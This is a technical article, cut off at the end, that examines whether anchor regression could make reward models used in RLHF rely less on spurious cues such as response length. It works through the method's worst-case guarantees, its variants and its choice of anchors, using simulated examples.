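# Anchor regression for reward models: can it reduce reliance on spurious annotation cues?

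## Reward models, spurious cues and changes at deployment

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses. Developers train it on human judgments of responses and then use its scores in place of further judgments, mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that trains a language model to match people's stated preferences. Reward models often learn to rely on features that merely correlate with favourable judgments, such as the length of an answer. Anchor regression, a statistical method from outside this field, adds a penalty to ordinary regression to limit prediction error when the data change in certain ways. It is an open question whether that penalty would also make a reward model rely less on such features.

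### Training on ratings and on comparisons

People judge responses either by pointwise rating, scoring a single response, or by pairwise comparison, choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgment for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness and four other attributes on five-point scales, then marked which of the two responses was better and by how much.

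To learn from ratings, Wang and colleagues took a language model and put a linear layer on top of it. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the linear layer forms a weighted sum of them. That sum is the reward, r(x, a), for response a to prompt x. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

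average of (rating − r(x, a))²

This is the criterion of ordinary least squares, except that the network also learns the features that enter the regression.

Comparisons need an extra step, because the data contain choices and no scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the standard solution. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

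P(judge prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Training then adjusts the rewards to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose two answers are equally good in content, answer a is 200 words longer, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the reward for every 100 words. Their rewards then differ by 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that the judge prefers the longer answer. If judges did choose the longer answer in 73% of such pairs, training would not change the 0.5.

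A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons predicts choices from the difference between two responses' rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so a judge who is equally generous to every response raises the ratings without affecting the comparisons.

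Neither ratings nor comparisons have proved clearly better for training reward models. In Wang and colleagues' data, preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, their best model trained on ratings alone reached 93.0, the best trained on comparisons alone 92.7, and a combination of the two 94.1. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples in which ratings and rankings of the same responses conflict, but different people supplied the two, so some of the conflict may come from differences between annotators rather than the form of the question. More recent work has added generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference*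 (2025) trains these alongside Bradley–Terry models.

### How developers use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. In RLHF, developers use the reward to train the language model itself. The language model is called the policy in both cases.

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution: the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, a)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the example above, with β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of the longer answer over an equally good short one by e², about 7.4, although the judges had favoured it by odds of only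 2.7 to 1. The policy can thus favour longer answers more strongly than the judges did, and a smaller β strengthens this effect.

### Length as a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature of a response that predicts human judgments in the training data but isn't what makes the response good. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, stress that the surface cues their reward model exploits predict the chosen response in the distribution behind the training data, not just in the sample. Collecting more of the same data would therefore not remove the correlation. A model's reliance on a cue is how much the reward changes when only the cue changes. In a linear model, this is the cue's coefficient, such as the 0.5 per 100 words above.

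Length is the usual example of a spurious cue, but it is an awkward one because longer answers often contain more information. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning responses were systematically longer, but often no better on the points that matter for safety. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information by altering GPT-4's answers. Pasting the same answer three times, which adds words but no information, lowered its win rate below that of the original. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. The judge was GPT-4 and not a person, so these results are weak evidence about human annotators, but they do show a judge responding to what the extra words contain.

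A reward model should therefore not necessarily ignore length. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length from the reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The right amount of reliance on length may also vary with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a good summary should be more concise than a good piece of creative writing, a difference that no single coefficient can express.

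Whether a feature is spurious depends on what else the model can measure. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Length may well be spurious if the list includes completeness, but if completeness is left out, length acts as a proxy for it and counts as relevant. A regression coefficient also depends on which other features are included, so we cannot say how much the reward should rely on length until those features are fixed.

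### What can change between data collection and deployment

A reward model that relies on length can predict judgments very well for as long as nothing changes. To see what might change, take a deliberately crude equation for a rating:

rating = level + b × length + everything else

RLHF itself produces new cue values. The policy writes longer answers, so length changes while b stays the same. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on answers to open-ended questions with a mean length of 169 tokens (word fragments). Optimising a policy against it raised the policy's average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The reward model ended up scoring text well beyond the typical length of its training data.

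Such changes do harm largely because they separate features that used to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this by fixing a preference rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then varying how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, the reward model chose correctly in 67.8% of unseen pairs like those in training, but in 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was negative. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.5%, so losing the training correlation explains only part of the drop. Both features were real components of quality, so the experiment shows the mechanism but does not measure reliance on length. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) also found that accuracy fell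 under distribution shift, and that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts.

A developer gets new judges when it changes vendor, redesigns the interface or opens the system to another group of users. In the mildest case, the new judges are stricter or more lenient, and only the overall level of the ratings changes. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric and agreed poorly, partly because each leaned in a consistent direction. The interface can also affect judgments. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing language models, cautions, without measuring these effects, that response speed is among the things that may sway a vote and that some users may not read both answers.

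Under a new rule, b itself changes, so the same extra length or the same joke counts for more, for less, or against the response. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, found this pattern across five public datasets. After controlling for length, they found that flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate in data from Reddit and from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so one cannot attribute the reversal to the judges alone, and Movva and colleagues call their features correlates of choice, not causes. Still, a reversal of sign is hard to explain by a change of level alone.

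Switching judges can change both the level and the rule at once. The distinction matters because anchor regression is designed for shifts, which add some amount to one or more variables without changing the equations that link them. Longer answers and a stricter panel are both shifts, but a different b is not, because it changes an equation.

### Hidden confounding

Some causes of both the cue and the judgment are missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a system whose users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than untrained users do. Their expertise is a hidden confounder because it influences both the kind of answer they receive and how they judge it, but the dataset does not record it.

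Adapted to length, with one more variable, the causal diagram has four arrows:

batch → expertise, expertise → length, expertise → rating, length → rating

Here "batch" is the round of data collection. One batch may come from hospital staff and the next from the general public. Batch is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the diagram causes it. Anchor regression requires observed exogenous variables, called anchors.

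An example with invented numbers shows the confounder's effect. Each variable is measured as a distance from its training average. Length equals expertise plus random variation of the same variance, and the rating equals 0.2 × length + expertise + noise. Length itself adds 0.2 per unit to the rating, but least squares fitted only to length and rating gives a coefficient of 0.7, because long answers tend to go to experts, who rate them higher.

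If a policy adds two units of length to every answer and the judges stay the same, ratings rise by 0.4, but the model predicts a rise of 1.4. A coefficient of 0.2 on length would have given the right prediction. If instead the next batch has more experts, so that expertise rises by two units, length also rises by two units and ratings rise by 2.4. The model again predicts 1.4. A coefficient of 1.2 would have matched this change, so protecting against a shift in expertise requires more reliance on length.

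### Two questions and no direct test

The question about anchor regression is therefore both whether its penalty lowers a reward model's worst-case prediction error over some range of shifts and whether it lowers the model's reliance on the spurious cue. In the calculation above, lowering the worst-case error also lowers reliance on the cue when the shift acts on length alone, but raises it when the shift acts through expertise. A developer scoring a new batch of human-judged data may care only about prediction error. For training a policy, reliance matters more, because the policy can lengthen its answers without changing who reads them.

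A direct test would train a reward model with the anchor-regression penalty, then measure its error on data from a new source and how its reward responds when only length changes. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have done this. Two papers from May 2026, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use the word "anchor" for something other than anchor regression. The ANCHOR method in the first paper keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those of a frozen copy of the original network.

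## What anchor regression guarantees for linear models

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method for data that come from several sources and may contain hidden confounders. Its main theorem concerns worst-case prediction error and assumes that all the variables are linearly related. A reward model built on a neural network doesn't satisfy that assumption exactly, but any guarantee for reward models would have to start from the linear result.

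### The model and the estimator

In this section X stands for the observed features of a response, such as its length and the amount of formatting. Y is the label, here a rating. H stands for hidden causes, such as the annotator's expertise, and A for the anchors, such as the data-collection batch. Each feature, label and hidden cause is a weighted sum of the others, plus noise, plus a contribution from the anchors:

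(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + M · A

The matrix B contains the strengths of the direct effects among X, Y and H, ε is the noise, and the matrix M contains the strength of each anchor's effect on each variable. The method can be used without knowing B or M, but it assumes that the anchors are independent of the noise and that X and Y have mean zero, which can be arranged by subtracting their averages. Anchors may affect the features, the hidden causes or the label. Older methods from econometrics are stricter because they require A to be an instrument, which is an anchor that affects the label only through the observed features.

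The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, Xᵀb, and the residual is Y − Xᵀb. Anchor regression splits the residual into the part that a linear regression on A can predict and a remainder. When A records the batch, the predictable part is the batch's average residual, and the remainder is each response's distance from that average. The method then chooses b to minimise

average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

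Suppose that ratings in one batch average 0.5 above the model's predictions, and ratings in another batch of the same size average 0.5 below. The second term is then γ × 0.25. A model can have a small overall error and still be systematically off in this way, and a larger γ increases the penalty for these batch-level errors.

Particular values of γ give familiar methods. γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares (OLS), because the remainder is uncorrelated with the predicted part and the two terms therefore add up to the ordinary average squared error. At γ = 0 only the remainder counts, which gives partialling out, a method that subtracts each batch's averages from the features and the ratings and then runs the regression on what is left. As γ goes to infinity, the estimator approaches two-stage least squares, which first predicts the features from the anchors and then regresses the label on those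 predictions. If A is an instrument and moves the features in enough independent directions, two-stage least squares recovers the causal coefficients.

Controlling for the batch by adding its label to the model as a feature has the same effect as setting γ = 0. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) describes this as the opposite of what anchor regression does with a large γ.

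Anchor regression is easy to compute by running OLS on transformed data. When the anchors are batches, the transformation multiplies each batch's average features and average rating by √γ and leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged. In general, the transformed features are X + (√γ − 1)ΠX, where Π is the projection onto the anchors, and the same formula transforms the ratings. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals from this OLS regression are not valid. Econometricians had used estimators of the same algebraic form, called k-class estimators, since the 1950s, mainly to reduce the variance of two-stage least squares. Anchor regression's new contribution was to connect γ with the size of a future shift.

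### Why the penalty equals a worst-case error

A shift replaces the anchors' contribution M · A with some other vector v. It leaves B and the distribution of the noise as they were. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every choice of b,

average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)² = largest average squared error under any shift v in C(γ)

The left side uses training data only, while the right side is about data that nobody has collected yet. C(γ) is the robustness set, the collection of shifts that the guarantee covers:

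C(γ) = all v such that vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ compares the two matrices direction by direction. In any direction, the square of the shift may be at most γ times the average squared movement that the anchors caused in that direction in training. The largest allowed shift therefore scales with √γ. Bühlmann and Ćevid give the example of γ = 5, which corresponds to perturbations √5 (about 2.2) times as large as the observed ones. If the anchors never moved anything in some direction, the set contains no shift in that direction, however large γ is.

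The proof is short. Because all the equations are linear, the residual under any shift is wᵀ(ε + v), where the weights w depend on b and B but not on the shift. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the cross term averages out:

average squared error under v = average of (wᵀε)² + (wᵀv)²

In the training data, v is M · A, so the anchors predict the part wᵀMA and the remainder is wᵀε. The first term above is the average squared remainder, which shifts do not change. The second term is at most γ times the average of (wᵀMA)² by the definition of C(γ), and some shift in the set reaches this bound. Adding the two terms gives the left side of the theorem.

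The equality holds for every b, so a developer who accepts the assumptions can use it to compute the worst-case error of any linear model, including one fitted by OLS. The shift may also vary randomly between responses, as long as its average square stays within the bound and it is independent of the noise. A policy that lengthened its answers mainly for expert users would violate the independence condition, because the added length would depend on expertise.

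*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) weakens one of the original assumptions. It proves the same equality when the anchors and the noise are merely uncorrelated, so some batches may be noisier than others. The guarantee then refers to noise averaged over all batches, so it does not cap the error in one unusually noisy batch.

### A worked example with length

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small simulated system in which A is an instrument. A slight change turns it into a case of purely spurious reliance on length:

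L = A + H + noise

Y = 2H + noise

Here L is the length of the response and H is the annotator's hidden expertise. The anchor A is +1 in half of the data and −1 in the other half. H and both noise terms have variance 1. Length has no effect on the rating and predicts it only because both depend on expertise.

With a length coefficient of b, the residual is (2 − b)H − bA plus noise from both equations. The anchor predicts the part −bA. The anchor-regression loss is therefore

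(2 − b)² + 1 + b² + γb²

and it reaches its minimum at b = 2/(2 + γ). Now let a new policy add t units to the length of every answer. The average squared error becomes (2 − b)² + 1 + b² + b²t², which gives the following values:

| Method | Length coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 3 | Error, shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 103.0 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 0.67 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 47.7 |
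| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 0.29 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.2 |
| Limit of large γ | 0.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A model that ignores length has the same error whatever the policy does, but it predicts less accurately than it could when nothing has changed, because it discards real information about the annotator's expertise. By Theorem 1, γ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error if the shift can be anything up to √5 (about 2.24). Over that range, its largest error is 4.4, against 5.4 for OLS and 5.0 for ignoring length. Among these three models, OLS predicts best for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression with γ = 5 between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the model without length beyond that. At a shift of 10, far outside the robustness set, the error for γ = 5 is more than twice that of ignoring length.

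In the original system, each unit of the feature also adds one unit to the label, so all the coefficients are exactly one higher and the errors are the same as here. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried a shift of 1.8 and found that partialling out, OLS and two-stage least squares all predicted worse than anchor regression did over large parts of the range of γ between its OLS value and infinity. The causal coefficient was among those that predicted worse, even though it was correct.

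The penalty in this example is γb², the same as in ridge regression, a standard technique that shrinks all coefficients towards zero. With one feature, and an anchor that moves only that feature, anchor regression is therefore ridge regression on the within-batch data, but the two methods differ once the anchor moves something else. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show that ridge regression minimises the largest possible error when independent measurement errors of limited size corrupt the features.

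### When the hidden variable shifts

Suppose instead that the batches differ in expertise and that length merely follows:

H = A + noise, L = H + noise, Y = 2H + noise

The anchor now predicts the part (2 − b)A of the residual, so the penalty is γ(2 − b)² and pulls the length coefficient towards 2. The solution is b = 2(1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.33 for OLS and 1.71 for γ = 5. If expertise then shifts by 0, 3 or 10, each of the four methods has the same error as in the table, because the two problems are mirror images. A larger γ protects as much as before, but it now increases the reliance on length. A model that ignores length is still correct about the effect of length, but its error at a shift of t is 5 + 4t², which is 41 at a shift of 3 and 405 at a shift of 10.

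These figures are an adaptation, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in a simulation where the hidden confounder shifts. They compare the fitted models' predictions with those from the true causal coefficient, which they assume is known. OLS, partialling out and anchor regression with γ = 5 all predicted better than the causal coefficient at every size of shift. OLS and partialling out predicted slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts and worse for medium and large ones.

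Theorem 1's guarantee covers prediction error but not coefficients. Whether a larger γ reduces reliance on a cue depends on which variables the anchors shift. The effect is harder to predict when anchors change the ratings directly, as when one batch has more generous judges.

### Which shifts the set contains

Real batches will often move several variables at once. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example where one anchor moves a feature by 1 and the hidden confounder by 2. The robustness set is then a line segment, containing feature shifts of size up to √γ, each paired with a confounder shift exactly twice as large. If the feature is length and the confounder is the readers' expertise, the set contains no shift in which answers get longer while expertise stays the same, and raising γ doesn't add one.

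A second anchor that moves only the feature turns the segment into an ellipse, which grows to include every combination of the two shifts as γ increases. Adding anchors therefore protects against more shifts, but it makes predictions needlessly conservative if the shifts from those anchors never recur at deployment.

With several anchors, it may also be impossible for the model to satisfy all of them. Let one anchor move length and another, independent of it and equally strong, move expertise, in the system above. To remove the influence of the first from the residual, the length coefficient must be 0; to remove that of the second, it must be 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the name "projectability condition" for the requirement that some b makes the anchor-predicted part of the residual vanish completely. It is equivalent to an equality of matrix ranks, which one can test on data:

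rank of Cov(A, X) = rank of [Cov(A, X), Cov(A, Y)]

The condition holds, for example, if there are at least as many features as anchors and Cov(A, X) has full rank. The worst-case error then levels off as γ grows, reaching 5 in the table. The condition fails in the system with two anchors and one feature. There, the best coefficient is a compromise of 1, and the worst-case error is 3 + 2γ, which grows without limit.

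If the condition holds, the coefficients in the limit of large γ leave residuals whose distribution stays the same under every shift in the anchors' directions, however large. Repeating the analysis on new data also gives the same coefficients, provided the shifts are in the same directions and the noise differs at most in overall scale. Bühlmann and Ćevid call these coefficients "diluted causal" because they are stable in the way causal coefficients are but need not equal them unless the anchors are instruments. When the batches differ in expertise, the limiting coefficient on length is 2 and would replicate perfectly, even though length has no effect on the rating.

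### Anchor stability as a check for confounding

Comparing solutions for different values of γ can give information about hidden confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients anchor stable if they are the same at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ, and prove that such coefficients are also the same at every value in between. If projectability also holds, the prediction error is the same under every shift in the anchors' directions, and OLS on shifted data would return the same coefficients.

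Anchor-stable coefficients are causal effects, and no hidden variable confounds the features and the label, if three further conditions hold: the causal diagram has no loops, some anchor acts directly on each feature, and no effects cancel exactly. The reasoning is that partialling out and two-stage least squares are correct under different assumptions. If they agree even though neither set of assumptions is certain, the simplest explanation is that there is no bias to correct.

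In the example where the anchor moves only length, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0 as γ grows, which correctly indicates a problem. The example with two anchors shows why projectability matters. The coefficient there is 1 at every γ, even though the true effect of length is zero. An anchor that has no influence on length would also leave the length coefficient unchanged, because the penalty would not depend on that coefficient. A developer could run this comparison with little computation on a linear model of ratings and treat a coefficient that changes with γ as a warning sign. A stable coefficient means little until the other conditions have been checked.

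### From worst cases to quantiles

A worst case over a set of shifts can be hard to relate to the batches a developer expects, but γ also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. If features, label and anchors jointly follow a normal distribution, the average squared error at any given value of the anchors is a constant plus the square of a mean residual, which is normally distributed across anchor values. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the anchor-regression loss equals a quantile of this error across anchor values, where γ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

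By this measure, OLS (γ = 1) minimises roughly the 68th percentile of the error, γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th, and γ = 5 minimises about the 97.5th. A version for separate datasets fits annotation batches better. If the batches differ only in their means, and each batch's shift is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, then γ = 3.84 minimises the error level that a new batch has a 95% chance of staying below.

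This percentile interpretation depends on the normality assumption. In the length example, the anchor takes only the values +1 and −1, so a new batch from the same source would always have a shift of size 1. OLS would be the best choice for every such batch, and no percentile would justify a larger γ. The only reason to use γ = 5 in that example is the expectation that future shifts will be larger than past ones.

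All these results assume unlimited data. For finite samples, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the extra worst-case error of a version that also favours sparse coefficients. The bound is proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients, inversely proportional to the size of the smallest batch, and depends only logarithmically on the numbers of features and batches. They recommend weighting the batches equally when the sizes are very uneven, because otherwise a few large batches dominate the penalty. Londschien also notes that random noise makes the squares of estimated batch averages too large, so with equal batches of n responses even an infinite γ acts only like a γ of about n. If each annotator were a separate anchor with 20 ratings, the effective γ could not go much above 20.

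### Rare but large shifts

Anchor regression measures past shifts by their average square, so a large shift that occurred in only a few batches gets little weight. In Londschien's example with two features, the environment shifts the first feature by 1 up or down in 90% of the data and the second by 3 up or down in the remaining 10%. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the second. The robustness set is therefore a circle, which includes the rare shifts only once γ reaches 10 and the radius reaches 3.

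At γ = 10 the set also includes shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never moved by more than 1. Suppose the first feature is length, which varies a little between most batches, and the second is formatting, which was very different in the responses one vendor's annotators saw. Protecting the model against another such vendor would then also protect it against changes in length three times as large as any on record, and that extra protection would make it less accurate on ordinary batches.

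Londschien's remedy, CVaR anchor regression, changes how the penalty averages over batches. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of cases:

average variance of the residual within batches + γ × average squared batch-mean residual over the worst fraction α of the data

Ordinary anchor regression is the case α = 1. With α = 0.1 in the example, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. The robustness set is then a diamond with its corners at the observed shifts, 1 along the first feature and 3 along the second. More generally, for a small enough α, the set consists of the observed shifts, their negatives and all weighted averages of these, scaled by √γ. The guarantee is exact, like Theorem 1's, and relies on the same linear model.

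Some better-known methods, such as GroupDRO, minimise the largest total error in any group. A batch of careless or inconsistent annotators has a high total error whatever the model does, so these methods can give that batch a lot of weight without making the model more robust. CVaR anchor regression applies the worst-case average only to the squared mean residual, not to the noise within batches. This seems to be an advantage for human ratings, where some annotators are much less consistent than others.

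How much a smaller α helps depends on the distribution of the shifts. If it is elliptical, such as a normal distribution, Londschien proves that a smaller α only rescales γ, and the estimates become more variable unless γ is adjusted to compensate. In simulations of three systems without elliptical shifts, a smaller α reduced both the median and the 90th percentile of the error with about 1,000 or more observations. Lowering α does not extend protection to directions in which no batch moved.

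### Shifts in unseen directions

The penalty restricts the coefficients only in combinations that the anchors have moved. An invented extension of the length example shows how much room this can leave. Let F be the amount of formatting, and let the same batch variable move both cues:

L = A + H + noise, F = A + noise, Y = 2H + noise

With coefficients b on length and c on formatting, the anchor predicts the part −(b + c)A of the residual. The penalty is therefore γ(b + c)², which is zero when c = −b. Opposite coefficients are also useful for predicting the rating, since L − F cancels the effect of the batch and leaves a cleaner measure of expertise. OLS gives coefficients of 0.80 on length and −0.40 on formatting, which become 0.67 and −0.67 in the limit of large γ. Neither cue affects the rating, but even an infinite penalty reduces the reliance on length only slightly and increases the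 reliance on formatting.

If length and formatting rise together, as they did in training, their effects cancel and the anchor solution's predictions don't change. If a policy adds 10 units of length and leaves formatting alone, the anchor solution's error is 48, compared with 67 for OLS and 5 for a model that ignores both cues. If length rises by 10 and formatting falls by 10, the anchor solution's error is 181, which is worse than the 147 for OLS. A reward model has thousands of internal features and perhaps a few dozen batches to constrain them, so there are far more ways for effects to cancel in training but not under a new policy.

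In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out how much robustness is possible in such cases. They allow shifts in the features but not in the label or the hidden causes, and they divide the possible shifts into seen and unseen directions. In the example, a joint rise in length and formatting is seen, and a rise in one with an equal fall in the other is unseen. Training data determine the causal coefficients only along the seen directions, so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well but imply different errors under an unseen shift.

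Their solution is to minimise the worst case over all the causal coefficients that fit the data as well as over all the shifts. This needs an assumed upper limit on the size of the causal coefficients, since otherwise the worst case would be infinite. The quantity to minimise is then

anchor-regression loss + γ′ × (K + size of b in the unseen directions)²

where γ′ sets the squared size of the unseen shifts and K is the largest possible size of the part of the causal coefficients that the data leave undetermined. No model can do anything about K, so the worst-case error grows in proportion to γ′ even for the best one. The model can, however, control its own coefficients in the unseen directions. Once γ′ passes a certain threshold, the best choice is to set them to zero. Kostin and colleagues describe such a model as abstaining from prediction in those directions.

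Anchor regression does not abstain, because its loss lacks the extra term. It is optimal in the limit where unseen shifts vanish, but when they are large, its error generally grows faster than the best model's. In simulations by Kostin and colleagues, the worst-case errors of both OLS and anchor regression rose much more steeply with unseen shifts than their own estimator's did. The pattern was similar in gene-expression data, where anchor regression performed worse than OLS as soon as the test data included some unseen directions.

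In the length and formatting example, abstaining means giving both cues the same coefficient, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the reward. With γ = 5, that coefficient is 0.09, while ordinary anchor regression gives 0.71 on length and −0.59 on formatting. Abstaining reduces the reliance on length but raises the average squared error on the training data from 3.5 to 4.7. It would also reduce the reliance on a feature that really made responses better, if no batch had ever moved that feature separately.

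## Which variables in preference data can serve as anchors

The developer's choice of anchors determines which shifts the guarantee covers. The guarantee on prediction error only requires that an anchor be observed, exogenous and variable within the training data. To reduce reliance on length, an anchor must also affect answer length and influence ratings only through length, and few variables in existing preference data do both.

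### Why length cannot be its own anchor

Using length itself as the anchor would penalize errors that length can predict, but this does not help a developer worried about length if some weighted sum of the reward model's internal features equals the length. The following proof was derived for this question and is not a published result.

If length is both a feature and the anchor, anchor regression gives the OLS solution for every γ above 0. One term of the loss measures the part of the residual that length doesn't predict, and the other, multiplied by γ, measures the part it does. The first term depends only on the other features' coefficients, because removing everything that length predicts also removes the length term. Once those coefficients minimize the first term, the length coefficient can be set to make the second exactly zero. Both terms are then at their minimum, so the solution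 doesn't depend on γ, and γ = 1 is OLS.

In the first length example, anchoring on length would leave the OLS coefficient at 0.67 even with γ = 1,000. With a ridge penalty, a larger γ is slightly counterproductive, because it gives the fit to length more weight against the penalty and the coefficient shrinks less. Length also isn't exogenous, since the annotator's expertise influences it. Bühlmann and Ćevid make this objection to anchors computed from the features themselves, such as their principal components.

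The proof applies to any anchor that can be recovered linearly from the features. Suppose the anchor in the length example is a randomly assigned instruction to write briefly or at length. If the instruction stays in the prompt, the reward model can use it as a feature, and the regression gives a coefficient of 1.00 on length and −1.00 on the instruction for every γ above 0. The model then relies on length more than it would under OLS without the instruction. To avoid this, the developer would have to remove the instruction from the prompt before training.

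*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same regression is also the best one for prediction if the developer knows the anchor's future value. If every answer will be t units longer, the best model uses the coefficient of 1.00 and subtracts t from each score. Its error in the example is 3.0 whatever t is, while the best method in the earlier table had an error of 4.8 at a shift of 3. But subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which response a policy prefers, so the policy would still gain one point of reward for each unit of length.

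### When the penalty increases reliance

If length is the only feature, the anchor-regression coefficient is a weighted average of two slopes. One comes from comparing responses within batches, the other from comparing the batches' averages:

length coefficient = (w × slope within batches + γ × k × slope between batches) / (w + γ × k)

Here w is the variance of length within batches and k is the variance of the batches' average lengths. The formula follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. A larger γ moves the coefficient towards the between-batch slope, so it increases reliance on length when both slopes are positive and the between-batch slope is larger. In both length examples of the previous section, w is 2, k is 1 and the within-batch slope is 1. The between-batch slope is 0 when the anchor moves only length, and 2 when it moves expertise.

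Now suppose that one vendor's annotators see longer answers and also happen to be more generous:

L = A + H + noise

Y = 3A + 2H + noise

Length still has no effect on the rating, but the between-batch slope is 3. The coefficient is (2 + 3γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.67 for OLS and 2.43 for γ = 5, and approaches 3 as γ grows. The errors below come from these two equations.

| Method | Length coefficient | Largest error in the robustness set for γ = 5 | Error if length alone rises by 3 |
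|---|---|---|---|
| OLS (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 2.43 | 8.7 | 60.2 |
| Ignoring length | 0.00 | 50.0 | 5.0 |

The guarantee holds here for shifts that add t to length and 3t to the ratings, such as when the developer hires another vendor whose annotators see longer answers and rate more generously. For these shifts, γ = 5 lowers the worst-case error by about a third compared with OLS. A policy that learns to write longer answers doesn't make the judges more generous, so the guarantee doesn't cover that change at any γ. In that case, the model trained with γ = 5 has twice the error of OLS.

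Oberst and colleagues describe the same effect in a medical setting, where smoking or poverty affects both a patient's present health and a later outcome. To make the prediction error independent of smoking, the coefficient on present health must equal its causal effect on the outcome plus the ratio of smoking's effect on the outcome to smoking's effect on present health. For the two vendors, this coefficient is 0 + 3/1 = 3.

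Both slopes are easy to estimate from ratings before choosing γ. With two batches, the between-batch slope is the difference in average rating divided by the difference in average length. If it is steeper than the slope within batches, the penalty will probably increase reliance on length. If the average lengths hardly differ, the estimate of the between-batch slope is very noisy, and the penalty has little effect until γ is large enough to weight that estimate heavily.

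In the vendor example, subtracting each vendor's average from its ratings but not from the lengths removes the 3A and brings the coefficient back to 2/(2 + γ). But it would push the coefficient towards zero even if length really did improve the answers, because the subtraction also removes the benefit that shows up between vendors. If the averages are subtracted from the features as well, the anchor can no longer predict the ratings or the features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues could not use tissue type as an anchor in gene-expression data for this reason, since normalisation within each tissue had already removed the differences in averages.

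### What public datasets record

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists missing annotator IDs and demographics among the common gaps in human-feedback data. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. Its 1,500 participants rated responses from 21 language models by moving a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM.

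A dataset can have many fields per person but few kinds of anchor. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) count 77 items of metadata about each user in PRISM and 28 in Community Alignment, but none in Community Alignment about individual conversations, turns or responses.

| Candidate anchor | Exogenous? | What it is likely to move | Available in PRISM or Community Alignment? |
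|---|---|---|---|
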